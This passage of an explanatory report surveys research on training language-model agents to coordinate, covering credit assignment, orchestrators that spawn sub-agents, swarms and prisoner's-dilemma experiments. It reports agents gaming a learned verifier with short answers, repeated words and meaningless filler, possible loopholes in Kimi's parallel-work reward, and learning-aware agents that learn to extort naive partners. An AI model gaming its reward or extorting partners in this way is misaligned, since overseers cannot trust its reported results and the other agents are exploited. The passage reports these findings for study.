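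The comparison with the trained single agent favors the team. In the puzzles, one team member wrote programs that the system ran, while the single agent had to choose its moves directly. In mathematics, only the team had a code interpreter. Even the untrained team beat the trained single agent in path planning, 71% to 47%, which suggests that this advantage mattered a lot. Zhao and colleagues also let a single agent revise its coding and mathematics answers over several turns, but it received no new feedback and usually did worse.

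A smaller experiment gives better evidence for joint training, though it covers only one task and one small model. Zhao and colleagues trained the two path-planning agents separately, using the 1.7-billion-parameter model. These agents scored 11.0% and 14.5% alone and 16.0% as a team. Agents trained together scored 96.0%, which fell to 6.0% when they swapped roles. Both teams had the same structure, so the difference between 16.0% and 96.0% comes from training the agents with each other.

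Joint training also took longer, with one round on code taking about ten minutes for the pair and five for the single agent. Under AT-GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.2% to 47.7% as the team grew to seven agents. But the pair in the main experiment had reached 57.0% with a different way of working, so adding agents was not necessarily a good use of computing power.

### Rewarding influence in a discussion

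An agent in a discussion can help by being right or by saying something that leads the others to the right answer. The MAPoRL method of Park and colleagues tries to reward both. The agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a majority vote settles the result. A trained verifier, itself a language model, estimates the probability that each answer is correct. An agent's reward at turn t is:

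R = [v + Σ γ^(t′−t) · v̄(t′)] / Σ γ^(t′−t)

Here v is the verifier's score for the agent's own answer, and v̄(t′) is the average score of all the agents at a later turn t′. The upper sum covers the later turns, the lower sum also includes turn t, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose an agent's first answer scores 0.2, but the group averages 0.8 and 0.9 in the next two turns. Without discounting, the agent receives (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63, for an answer that was probably wrong. The rule still divides credit only roughly, because the agent receives this credit whether or not its answer caused the improvement.

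Park and colleagues added bonuses for particular changes of mind. With a bonus for following a correct majority, agents abandoned a right answer that the majority also held in 2.7% of cases, down from 5.3%. A bonus for wrong answers that led others to improve changed every measure of the group's behaviour by less than one percentage point. All the bonuses together raised accuracy only modestly.

The same work includes a test of whether training one agent alone produces collaboration, but it uses a simple game instead of language models. In each turn, a player either collaborates or acts independently. Acting independently earns more at first, but both players receive the full reward of 1 once they have collaborated enough. In a two-turn version, a player whose partner collaborates with a fixed probability π should collaborate if:

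(1 − R_ind) · π ≥ R_ind − R_col

R_ind and R_col are the immediate rewards for acting independently and for collaborating. If R_ind is 0.5 and R_col is 0.2, π has to be at least 0.6 for a player to learn to collaborate, so a player whose partner collaborates half the time learns to act alone. In simulations with 10 and 20 turns, players facing fixed partners that collaborated 50 to 70% of the time tended to avoid collaboration. Two players that adapted to each other collaborated much more.

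The two-turn formulas support joint training less strongly than the simulations do. Park and colleagues prove that two learning players settle on collaboration if 1 > 3R_ind − 2R_col. This is equivalent to the condition above with π = 0.5, so in the two-turn game, training together produces no more collaboration than training with a partner that collaborates half the time. The benefit appears only in the longer games, where the fixed partner never reacts to the player, whereas a language model that reads its partner's messages reacts even without training.

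Park and colleagues trained two copies of Phi-3-mini, a language model with 3.4 billion parameters, and tested them in groups of three on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before training, the second turn of discussion changed 10.2% of answers from wrong to right and 9.1% from right to wrong. After training, those figures were 14.3% and 2.3%. The models' scores when answering alone barely changed, from 60.9% before training to between 60.4% and 61.1% after, so they had learned to make better use of the discussion. The experiments don't show whether one model trained to revise its own answers would learn to do the same.

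The skill transferred to a different subject. Models trained on ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another, reached 72.0% on GSM8K after three turns. Untrained models reached 68.8% after two turns and dropped to 64.0% after three. Models trained on GSM8K scored 50.7% on ANLI, and untrained models scored at best 48.6%. However, both tasks used the same kind of discussion, so the models did not have to learn a new way of working together.

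Imitation did not teach this skill. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the best 1,280 of 12,800 discussions between untrained agents, its accuracy after three turns fell by 11.4 points. Records of untrained teams were also poor training data in the preference-learning study by Liu, Li and colleagues.

Agents can also find text that a learned verifier scores too highly, a problem that a program checking answers largely avoids. Some agents gave very short answers, repeated words or added symbols after the final answer. On ANLI, some wrote meaningless text to reach the minimum length. Park and colleagues had to add penalties and a separate check for proper reasoning.

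### Training only the agent that decides

Training only one agent in a team avoids the need to divide credit among its members. *MAESTRO* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which three agents each propose several solutions, and a central agent, the only one trained, picks one solution and explains its choice. The other three read the chosen solution and the explanation before the next round.

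The method separates coverage, the probability that at least one proposal is right, from identification, the probability that the central agent picks a right proposal when there is one. The team with Llama-3.1-8B solved 0.976 × 0.892 = 87.0% of the GSM8K problems before training and 0.977 × 0.914 = 89.3% afterwards. Almost all the improvement came from better identification, as intended.

Credit assignment is still a problem within the central agent's answer, because a correct choice can come with a bad explanation. Yang and colleagues therefore use two losses. One works like GRPO but changes only the probability of the words that state the choice. The other ranks the explanations, making those for better candidates more probable than those for worse ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent. AMC is a mathematics competition.

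| Central agent | GSM8K | MATH | AMC | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 87.0 | 59.2 | 23.7 | 62.7 |
| Fine-tuned on examples | 87.7 | 59.8 | 24.8 | 63.2 |
| Trained with GRPO | 88.7 | 61.3 | 26.3 | 65.4 |
| Trained with separate losses | 89.3 | 62.9 | 28.5 | 66.9 |

Training with separate losses raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points over ordinary GRPO. Without the second loss, which ranks explanations, accuracy fell to 88.1% on GSM8K and 26.1% on AMC, slightly below GRPO, so that loss accounts for the gain.

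Yang and colleagues report larger gains over other multi-agent systems, but much of that lead existed before training. The best competing system scored 84.9% on GSM8K, and their system, Maestro, beat that without training. Their main comparisons also omit a single-agent system trained with reinforcement learning, which could have gained just as much.

### Changing one message and running the team again

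The most direct way to measure a message's value is to replace it and see how the outcome changes. In a physical task, this would require restoring the world to its earlier state, but a team that communicates only in text can restart from a saved record. Chen, Sun and colleagues use such restarts in a method called C3. At each step, it samples alternative messages, lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one, and gives each message an advantage equal to its average reward minus the average reward of the alternatives.

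In the main experiment, one agent wrote a plan and another wrote the solution. Each problem had two plans, with four solutions per plan. Suppose three solutions succeed after plan A and one after plan B. Plan A's advantage is its success rate minus plan B's, or 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and plan B's is −0.5. The trainer scores the solver separately, comparing each solution with the average of the other solutions to the same plan. After plan A, the failed solution has an advantage of 0 − 1 = −1, and each successful one has 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A good plan therefore loses much less credit when the solver makes a mistake.

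Chen and colleagues trained the team, which used Qwen3-4B, five times with each method, using eight complete results per problem. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the team scored 82.8% with C3, 74.5% with MAGRPO and 69.3% with a centralised critic. On the easier GSM8K, C3 and MAGRPO tied at 93.4%. These tests limited each answer to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048, C3 improved on the untrained model by only 2.3 points on average across four tests.

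They also measured how well a critic estimates the value of messages. The critic's ranking of alternative messages had a correlation of 0.29 with a ranking based on 16 new runs per message. C3's ranking, which used four runs per message, had a correlation of 0.69. Two rankings that each used 16 runs per message had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the best that could be expected.

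The method has two limits. It requires the record to contain everything that affects later agents, which is difficult if they use a live website or change files outside the system. It also gives little guidance in long chains. Chen and colleagues split the runs for each opening message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. In the longest chain, the first message made too little difference to the result for the messages to be ranked reliably.

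Other methods estimate what the team would achieve without a particular agent. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the result when it joins each possible group of the others. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that computing this exactly often takes too much computation, and proposes less demanding baselines that penalise agents for relying on others' work. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, which samples some of the groups instead. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), SHARP improved results by an average of 23.7% over single agents and 14.1% over other teams. Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent also changes what every later agent reads. The comparison shows whether having the agent was useful, but not which of its possible messages would have been best.

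### How the results depend on the baseline

Better credit assignment can help one team outperform another even if neither outperforms a single agent. Teams also usually generate more text, which can raise accuracy by itself. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) examined nine studies of multi-agent systems at run time. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared when the single model could also produce several answers and combine them.

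In one set of results in that review, from Choi and colleagues, for example, five agents that debated were less accurate than a simple vote on five separate answers (71.5% against 74.7%), though both beat a single answer (67.0%). *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) likewise found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions with several steps when both used the same number of reasoning tokens. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times the computing power only tied with one agent, at 73.9%. These results do not cover joint training, but they show how strong the single-agent baseline has to be.

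In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the strictest controls to trained teams. They trained three kinds of team on mathematics and code, using Qwen3 models of three sizes. In the first, one agent answers and another checks the answer and can ask for a revision. In the second, three agents answer and a fourth combines their answers. In the third, one agent plans, three work on solutions and another writes the final answer. The table covers teams in which each role has its own trained weights, and shows each team's lead, in percentage points, over one answer from a model trained alone.

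| Task and model size | Trained single model | Check and revise | Vote | Plan and combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 0.6 billion | 31.4% | +8.2 | −2.8 | +4.7 |
| Mathematics, 1.7 billion | 49.9% | +7.6 | +1.0 | +5.5 |
| Mathematics, 4 billion | 66.6% | +8.6 | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| Code, 0.6 billion | 11.8% | +3.5 | +1.3 | +4.1 |
| Code, 1.7 billion | 19.4% | +3.3 | −0.5 | +2.4 |
| Code, 4 billion | 33.3% | −3.0 | −1.1 | +0.3 |

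They then put the model trained alone into every role of each team, without training it for those roles. It matched or beat the jointly trained teams that voted or planned. Only the jointly trained checking team beat it, in mathematics at every size and in code at the two smaller sizes.

Even the checking team learned a fairly simple kind of coordination. Its checker mostly sent back answers that had hit the length limit, and the other agent learned to finish them in the next turn. At the two larger model sizes, a fixed rule of retrying every unfinished answer did about as well as the trained checker. Letting the single model write one longer answer also closed most of its gap with the team at those sizes.

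Credit assignment explains only part of the weak results. The voting agents received the team's reward, so an agent could earn a point for a wrong answer when the others were right. Zeng and colleagues tried scoring each voter on its own answer, but the voters still ended up less accurate than a model trained alone. The researchers trained each team only once, so small differences may be noise.

The table below sets out what the main studies compared.

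| Study | Against the untrained team | Against a trained single agent | With similar computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, MAGRPO, coding without feedback | 71.2% against 40.1% on CoopHumanEval | 71.2% against 66.7%, a gap of less than one problem | Similar total model size and response time |
| Zhao and colleagues, AT-GRPO, 8 billion parameters | Better on all nine tests, by 0.1 to 82 points | Better on all nine, but the single agent lacked the team's tools | Not matched |
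| Park and colleagues, MAPoRL | Better in both subjects | Tested only in a simple game | Untrained agents could write answers twice as long |
| Yang and colleagues, Maestro | Better by 2.3 points on GSM8K and 4.8 on AMC | Not in the main comparison | Same rounds, agents and samples as other untrained systems |
| Chen and colleagues, C3 | Better by 2.3 points on average with longer answers | Not in the main comparison | Same number of complete results as MAGRPO |
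| Zeng and colleagues, three kinds of team | Better in every case | Only the checking team beat the single model placed in the same roles | A longer single answer closed most of that lead at the larger sizes |

The strongest remaining evidence for joint training is the path-planning experiment with AT-GRPO, in which separately trained agents failed when placed in the same team structure. One agent in that experiment had to interpret the output of another's program, which neither had practised alone. In Zeng and colleagues' voting teams, by contrast, every agent solved the same problem from the same text, which ordinary training had already prepared it to do. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages cannot add information about the answer when all the agents start with the same information, although writing them may still help a model reason. Joint training would have a better chance of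 showing a benefit in tests where agents hold different information or tools, provided the single agent used for comparison has access to all of them.

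## Training one model to run a team of copies

Developers of commercial models have published little about how they train agents to coordinate, but they have been fairly open about one method. They train a model to act as an orchestrator, which starts copies of itself as sub-agents, gives each a part of the job and combines their results. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced this training in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report on the model of that name. About half a year earlier, Epoch AI had predicted that developers would replace hand-written roles in this way. The method is part of post-training, like the experiments with shared and divided rewards.

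### How Moonshot trains the orchestrator

Moonshot gave K2.5 tools for creating sub-agents and delegating tasks to them, because an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls one after another takes longer as the job grows. According to Kimi's announcement, K2.5 directs its sub-agents without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows. It learns to do this through parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL).

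Only the orchestrator learns during this training, and the sub-agents' weights stay fixed. The Prompt Engineering Guide, an online reference, gives two reasons, the first of which is credit assignment. If a sub-agent made something up but the orchestrator noticed and discarded it, a shared reward would still reinforce the fabrication. Fixing the sub-agents' weights prevents this because the update can change only the orchestrator's behavior.

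The second reason is stability. Fixed sub-agents behave like any other tool, so training the orchestrator is an ordinary single-agent problem. Training several agents at once is harder because team rewards are noisy and each agent's partners keep changing.

Because only the central agent is trained, the sub-agents never learn to write more useful reports, question a badly worded task or warn that two of them are doing the same work. Yang and colleagues' Maestro has the same limitation, since they also trained only its central agent.

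PARL's reward has three parts. The main one scores the quality of the final result. With this part alone, the orchestrator tends to do everything itself, one step at a time, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. This probably happens because a model that has mostly practised working alone does better that way at first, and reinforcement learning then strengthens the habit. The players in the climbing game settle on a safe action for a similar reason.

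The second part of the reward therefore encourages the orchestrator to run sub-agents at the same time. This creates a new loophole, since the orchestrator could earn this part by starting sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The third part at least partly closes the loophole by rewarding subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The orchestrator could presumably still earn both parts by assigning trivial subtasks, so the score for the final result has to outweigh these two parts.

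PARL also counts time in an unusual way. It measures cost in critical steps, which include only the longest branch of each parallel stage:

T = Σₖ (mₖ + maxᵢ sₖ,ᵢ)

Here mₖ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage k, and sₖ,ᵢ is the number sub-agent i takes in that stage. If the orchestrator takes 2 steps and starts three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the job counts as 2 + 30 = 32 steps. The same work in series would take 2 + 10 + 12 + 30 = 54.

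Under this measure, the orchestrator gains a lot by splitting the long branch and nothing by speeding up the two short ones. If two sub-agents could each do half of the 30 steps, the total would fall from 32 to 17. But the measure doesn't account for total computation. A fourth sub-agent that spent 25 steps on something useless would leave the count at 32. The answer might arrive just as quickly, but a customer who pays for every token would pay more.

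### Reported gains and what developers disclose

Moonshot reported teams of up to 100 sub-agents taking up to 1,500 coordinated steps. *Kimi K2.5* reports a speedup of up to 4.5 times over a single agent.

This comparison combines the effect of PARL with the effect of working in parallel, which saves time even without training. Parallel work made Claude Research, whose roles were written by hand, up to ten times faster on complex queries. The two systems did different tasks, so these figures do not show which is better, but a large speedup is clearly poor evidence of trained coordination. An ablation would be much better evidence. Moonshot could run the same swarm with an orchestrator not trained with PARL, or train one without the reward for parallel work. Company reports rarely include such ablations.

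Later Kimi models kept the feature. According to Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, K2.6 raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. K2.6 also came with a preview of "Claw Groups", in which agents from different vendors work together. Kimi's July 2026 announcement of K3 emphasizes long jobs by one agent, such as spending up to 24 hours speeding up code for graphics processors. Kimi's site for K3.1 Pro, released in October, still lists Agent Swarm among its showcases.

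Outside researchers cannot easily run the missing ablations. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July but did not publish all of the training data, reward models and training pipeline, according to the Chinese news report *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (许, 2026). Even with those materials, the scale would be an obstacle, because Moonshot created about 51.2 million isolated working environments for agents while training and testing K3.

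Other companies sell similar features but disclose less about the training behind them. The table summarises what Zhang found in public documents.

| Product | What the developer describes | Training for coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | An orchestrator that starts and directs sub-agents | Disclosed: PARL |
| Codex (OpenAI) | An app for managing software agents that work in parallel | Not disclosed |
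| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Built-in and user-defined sub-agents; sixteen copies of Claude that jointly built a C compiler | Not disclosed |

OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether they do such training, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much of their products' performance comes from the models' weights and how much from the surrounding software. Zhang treats the Kimi figures as the company's description of what the product can do, since nobody has reproduced them independently.

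The survey also divides an orchestrator's work into five decisions: when to start a sub-agent, which agent to give a task, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. None of the 84 works Zhang collected described an explicit reinforcement learning method for deciding when to stop. A system that can start 300 sub-agents could waste a lot of computation by stopping too late.

### Training the sub-agents as well

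Some methods do train the sub-agents. *General learned delegation by clones* (Li, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) proposes SELFCEST, in which a root agent can call copies of itself, or clones. The root and its clones share the same weights, so each update changes them all. The model has to learn both how to delegate tasks and how to carry out tasks delegated to it.

All the copies share one reward. Li and colleagues show that training on this reward moves the shared weights in the right direction on average, because the log probability of a whole run is a sum with one term for each copy, as in preference learning for teams. But the updates are noisy, for the same reason that led Moonshot to keep its sub-agents fixed. To deal with this, Li and colleagues multiply each clone's advantage by a gate, which is 1 if the clone returns a final answer that the software can read and 0 otherwise.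 This removes the worst failures from the update.

The gate is crude and can penalize a clone for correct work. In one diagram, a clone calculates correctly but receives a negative advantage because the root's answer is wrong. The gate also introduces a bias, which the researchers accept in return for less noise. They tried a more precise gate that counted a clone only if its result appeared in the root's final reasoning, but it worked badly because the root sometimes reached the same numbers independently and the clone got credit for them. Training without any gate was less stable and ended with lower rewards.

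SELFCEST has no payment for parallel work. It makes delegation attractive by penalising long texts. A correct final answer earns 1 point, from which the trainer subtracts:

0.3 × (1 − e^(−x/256)) + 0.2 × (1 − e^(−y/512))

Here x is the number of tokens the root wrote beyond its first 512, and y is the same excess for the clone that wrote the most. If the root writes 768 tokens and that clone writes 1,024, the penalties are about 0.19 and 0.13, and the reward is 0.68. The root can avoid its penalty by delegating work to clones. Like PARL's critical steps, the formula counts only the clone with the longest output, so adding more clones that write the same amount does not increase the penalty.

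Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on arithmetic with up to ten operations and numbers up to ten million. The trained model solved more problems than the original and generated an average of 930 tokens, compared with the original's 1,924. A version trained with the same reward but without clones averaged 1,455 tokens.

This last comparison is the right one to make, but it was not quite fair, because the single model faced the same penalty for writing more than 512 tokens and could not delegate. Li and colleagues think this is why it did surprisingly badly when allowed more than about 1,500 tokens, and they lacked the computing power to train it with a higher limit. Long arithmetic also suits delegation unusually well, because the terms of an expression can be worked out separately and each result is a single number. Li and colleagues report that, with the same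 total computation, SELFCEST also improved accuracy on tasks that are harder to divide, namely competition mathematics and questions whose answers are spread across long documents.

Two other methods in Zhang's survey, M-GRPO and WideSeek-R1, also train sub-agents on the team's outcome. M-GRPO extends GRPO's comparisons to a hierarchy of agents, and WideSeek-R1 trains teams for broad searches, with more sub-agents searching in parallel. Training all the agents could produce sub-agents whose reports suit the orchestrator better than a fixed sub-agent's would, but with the instability that PARL avoids.

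### Copies without a leader

A team of copies does not need an orchestrator. In November 2026 the AI company Hugging Face published an example in which four equal copies of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to pool information. *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (Burtenshaw and Rasul, 2026) presents the example as a tutorial that readers can run in about five hours on two H200 processors for roughly $50.

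Each agent receives a whole number from 1 to 99 and knows only its own number and its teammates' names. The agents can send messages and read their inboxes. The team succeeds if any one of them submits all four numbers in ascending order, including duplicates. 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), a Chinese report on the experiment, describes the reward, which is zero for a failed attempt and otherwise depends on how much the team wrote:

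R = 1 − 0.25 × (tokens used / tokens allowed)

The whole team may use 36,864 tokens, so a correct answer that uses half of them gets a reward of 0.875. Sending messages gets no reward in itself. At each update, the team tried 32 problems eight times each, and the trainer compared the eight attempts at each problem as MAGRPO does. The table compares averages over the first five and last five of the 75 updates.

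| Measure | Updates 1–5 | Updates 71–75 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 6.56% | 82.34% |
| Tokens per attempt | 12,827 | 8,026 |
| Messages per attempt | 3.48 | 6.28 |
| Messages to the whole team | 2.38 | 5.73 |
| Attempts in which every agent sent exactly one message to the whole team | 4.06% | 18.20% |

The agents sent nearly twice as many messages but wrote 37% less text overall. The team solved 26 of 32 new problems (81%), so it had not simply memorised the training problems. When the developers of Hugging Face's training library ran the lower-compute version, with 50 updates and fewer attempts per update, the agents reached 60.9%.

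Early in training, the team solved only 37.5% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, so it could learn nothing from the other 62.5%. Reinforcement learning still worked, which suggests that a team can start with very little skill in coordination as long as it sometimes succeeds.

According to 智东西, one attempt by the trained team also beat eight attempts by the untrained team, 82.3% to 37.5%, using about a thirteenth of the tokens. This shows that training helped more than repeated attempts, but not that the task needed a team. A single agent given all four numbers would only have had to sort a short list, with no coordination.

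The task comes from *s³* by Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), who ran a larger version of the experiment with proper controls. They trained teams of four for 200 updates and gave each agent a random name in every attempt, so the agents could not settle on a rule such as "agent 1 collects the numbers". These teams succeeded 93% of the time. Teams trained to imitate their own successful attempts reached 35%, and teams whose members were each rewarded only for their own correct list reached 13%.

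The last result clearly shows the effect of a shared reward. With individual rewards, sending a number helped only an agent's teammates, so more and more agents waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many ended up never sending anything. When the agents shared a reward, they learned to send their numbers first and read afterwards.

Jha and colleagues then tested the same models in larger teams without further training. With eight agents, they succeeded more than twenty times as often as the teams trained by imitation, and they still did better with twelve. With sixteen, every method did poorly. If each message reaches its recipient and is correctly recorded with probability q, an agent in a team of N has everyone's numbers with probability q^(N−1). For q = 0.9, this is 73% with four agents and 21% with sixteen. Larger teams therefore need a higher q to do equally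 well.

A second task tested whether the team could beat agents working alone. The agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit, with 27 dead ends or exits at the deepest level, and any one of them could find it without help. Jha and colleagues compared the team with an equal number of copies of a model that had trained alone. Both models had the same number of training runs, and each agent had the same token limit. With four agents, the team's lead was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but with six it was significant, at about seven percentage points.

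The messages helped the agents divide the search. All the agents saw the doors in the same order, so without messages they tended to choose the same first door, and they did much worse if the exit was behind the third door. With messages, they did about equally well wherever the exit was, and success was 19 points higher than for teams trained without messages.

However, this worked only when the models had first learned from demonstrations, which for the team included examples of messages. Without the demonstrations, the four-agent team had no significant advantage over the solo agents. Agents with individual rewards did about as well as those with a shared reward, because any of them could use a teammate's report to reach the exit and earn its own reward.

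Jha and colleagues write that they are the first to show that trained teams with no fixed roles or turns can beat solo agents with matched budgets. They mention one other system with a collective reward, Avalon-M1, which has a built-in "CEO" that hires specialists, but note that it does not establish such a gain. Their evidence comes from two artificial tasks, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and one training run per condition. The gain of seven points is also modest compared with what the same team achieved when its members held different information. This agrees with the earlier evidence from path planning that training agents together helps most when they depend on one another.

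### How well current models direct a team

Large commercial models have probably had more varied training than any of these small ones. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of the large models as orchestrators in August 2026. Its 400 test cases come from eight tasks, including downloading batches of files, reading more than 24 documents at once, finding the cause of a computer failure, exploring an unknown map for treasure and filling in a table from web searches.

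The orchestrator could not use tools or answer by itself, and the researchers hid part of the task from it. It had to choose sub-agents from a fixed pool of six smaller models made by different companies. The test therefore measures how well a model directs other models, though for most orchestrators the sub-agents were not copies of themselves. The table shows average scores and scores on three of the tasks for seven of the ten orchestrators. The last row shows the best of the small models working alone.

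| Orchestrator | Average of all tasks | Causes of failures | Treasure hunt | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 40.6 | 7.1 | 0.8 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.4 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 30.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.6 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 29.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 12.1 |
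| GPT-5 mini, alone | 24.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Kimi K2.5, the only model in the test whose developer is known to have trained it as an orchestrator, came ninth out of ten. It was second on the two tasks that depend most on exploring and gathering evidence, but near the bottom on web search. It also ran the most sub-agents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running a moderate number. Gao and colleagues calculated the time saved as the time the work would have taken in series divided by the time it took.

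Rewarding a model for parallel work might well lead it to start too many sub-agents, but the result has other possible explanations. Qwen3.5 397B also ran many sub-agents at once, though nobody has reported training it with a method like PARL. K2.5 may be a weaker model than GPT-5.4, and in SwarmBench it had to work with unfamiliar sub-agents in unfamiliar software. The scores do show that K2.5's published training as an orchestrator was not enough to make it a good orchestrator in general.

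The orchestrated teams outscored GPT-5 mini partly because larger models directed them. Claude Haiku 4.5 allows a closer comparison because it was tested both alone and directing a team. It scored 33.1 with a team and 23.8 alone, though it did better alone at downloading files and finding the causes of failures. These scores also do not account for differences in cost.

Gao and colleagues had a language model rate how well each orchestrator divided the task, delegated the parts and combined the sub-agents' results. Combining the results consistently received the lowest ratings. This skill would be a sensible target for training, because even perfect partial results are of little use if the orchestrator cannot turn them into one answer. Changing the prompt may also help. The researchers extracted advice from records of earlier runs, including notes on what each available sub-agent was good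 at, and added it to the orchestrator's prompt. This improved performance on several tasks without changing the weights.

### Copies and other partners

Nearly all the training in this section pairs a model with itself. Copies share the same habits, so an orchestrator's vague instruction may work because the sub-agent fills in the missing details as the orchestrator would have. In the Cat and Dog game, separately written programs scored far worse together than the two halves of one program. A trained swarm could likewise work poorly with other models, and tests that use only copies wouldn't reveal it.

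An orchestrator also has unusual power over its partners. It decides what they work on, and they report back when they finish. A member of an ordinary team has to find out what information the others have, which they may not share unless asked.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in that position. In one scenario, four team members had to advise a pilot on where to land, and each knew different facts. The ground liaison recommended landing zone Bravo, which had fire and medical crews standing by. Kimi used its own weather report to rule out another zone, Charlie, and then agreed with the liaison. Nobody asked what Bravo's crew had said, and the jet went to Bravo, where the runway was flooded.

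Kimi failed all six runs, three of them at a high reasoning setting, because it did not ask a teammate for a fact it needed. It was able to weigh the evidence, since it chose the right zone when it had all the facts and worked alone. An orchestrator whose sub-agents always report back gets little practice at asking for missing information. However, one scenario is weak evidence about teamwork in general, and it cannot show whether training as an orchestrator made Kimi better or worse at this kind of task.

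## Training experiments with agents that have their own goals

A shared reward is suitable only when everyone wants the same result. When a buyer's agent bargains with a seller's, a lower price helps the buyer and hurts the seller. The buyer's developer could reward its agent for the combined gain of both sides, but the agent would then have no incentive to negotiate a lower price, so buyers wouldn't want it. Researchers therefore give each agent its own reward in these situations, both when training small networks from scratch and when post-training language models.

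### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows the rewards that Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) used in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, with the player's own reward first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
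| Player cooperates | 1 and 1 | −1 and 2 |
| Player defects | 2 and −1 | 0 and 0 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2. Two cooperators therefore earn 1 point each and two defectors earn nothing, but each player does better by defecting, whatever its partner does.

Reinforcement learning trains agents to follow this incentive. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 2p − 1 on average and defecting earns 2p. Defecting always earns 1 point more, so training makes it more likely. The partner's training has the same effect, and both agents end up defecting and earning 0. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests whether changing the rules of such games can sustain cooperation, reaches the same conclusion from earlier research on agents that learn independently in one-off dilemmas.

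Repeating the game makes cooperation possible. A player using the strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Over 100 rounds, two such players earn 100 points each. A player that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 2 points in the first round and nothing afterwards. More generally, if cooperating now raises the probability that the partner cooperates in the next round by r, the player loses 1 point now and gains 2r points on average in the next round. Cooperating therefore increases the player's total if r is above 0.5.

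Learning to cooperate is difficult because partners rarely react strongly to an agent's choices at the start of training, so defection earns more. Mutual defection and mutual tit-for-tat are both equilibria of the endlessly repeated game, but ordinary learning usually leads to mutual defection.

### Learning-aware training

A partner that does not react within a game may still react between games, because its own training makes rewarded actions more likely. An agent can use this to influence what its partner learns. Meulemans and colleagues call agents trained to do this "learning-aware" and call ordinary independent learners "naive".

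In their method, the two agents play a series of games, with B games running in parallel at each stage. The naive agent updates its weights after every stage. The learning-aware agent can see its history from earlier games and updates its weights only at the end of the series. The trainer credits each of its actions with:

C = (S + L)/B

S is the reward the agent earns in the rest of the current game, and L is its total reward in all the parallel games at later stages. L covers every game because the naive agent learns from the whole batch, so an action in one game can change how the naive agent behaves in all the games that follow.

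The learning-aware agents learned to extort naive partners, meaning they rewarded a partner just enough to keep it cooperating on unfair terms. Suppose an agent cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates earns 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 points a round, more than the 0 it would earn by always defecting. The extorting agent earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 points a round.

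When two agents that had learned extortion trained against each other, they became cooperative, because each now faced a partner that rewarded cooperation. In the example, an agent gives up 1 point by cooperating and gets back 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points, so both agents gain by cooperating more.

Learning-aware agents that trained only with one another never escaped mutual defection. They could not watch a partner learn, so they could not discover that their actions would influence it. Cooperation emerged reliably only in a mixed group, where training with naive partners led the agents to extort them, and training with other learning-aware agents turned that extortion into cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues found the same pattern in a game where two players pick apples and must clean a river to keep the apples growing. The trained agents shared the cleaning more fairly with one another and left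 more of it to naive partners.

### Training with varied partners

In February 2026, a Google team that included Meulemans simplified the method considerably by no longer dividing the agents into naive and learning-aware ones (Weis, Wołczyk et al., 2026, *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*). They relied instead on a network's ability to adapt to its partner during a game by reading the game's history, without any change to its weights.

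Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds, with the rewards in the table above. A learning agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consists of five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The researchers do not tell the agent which kind of partner it has, so it must infer this from the partner's moves.

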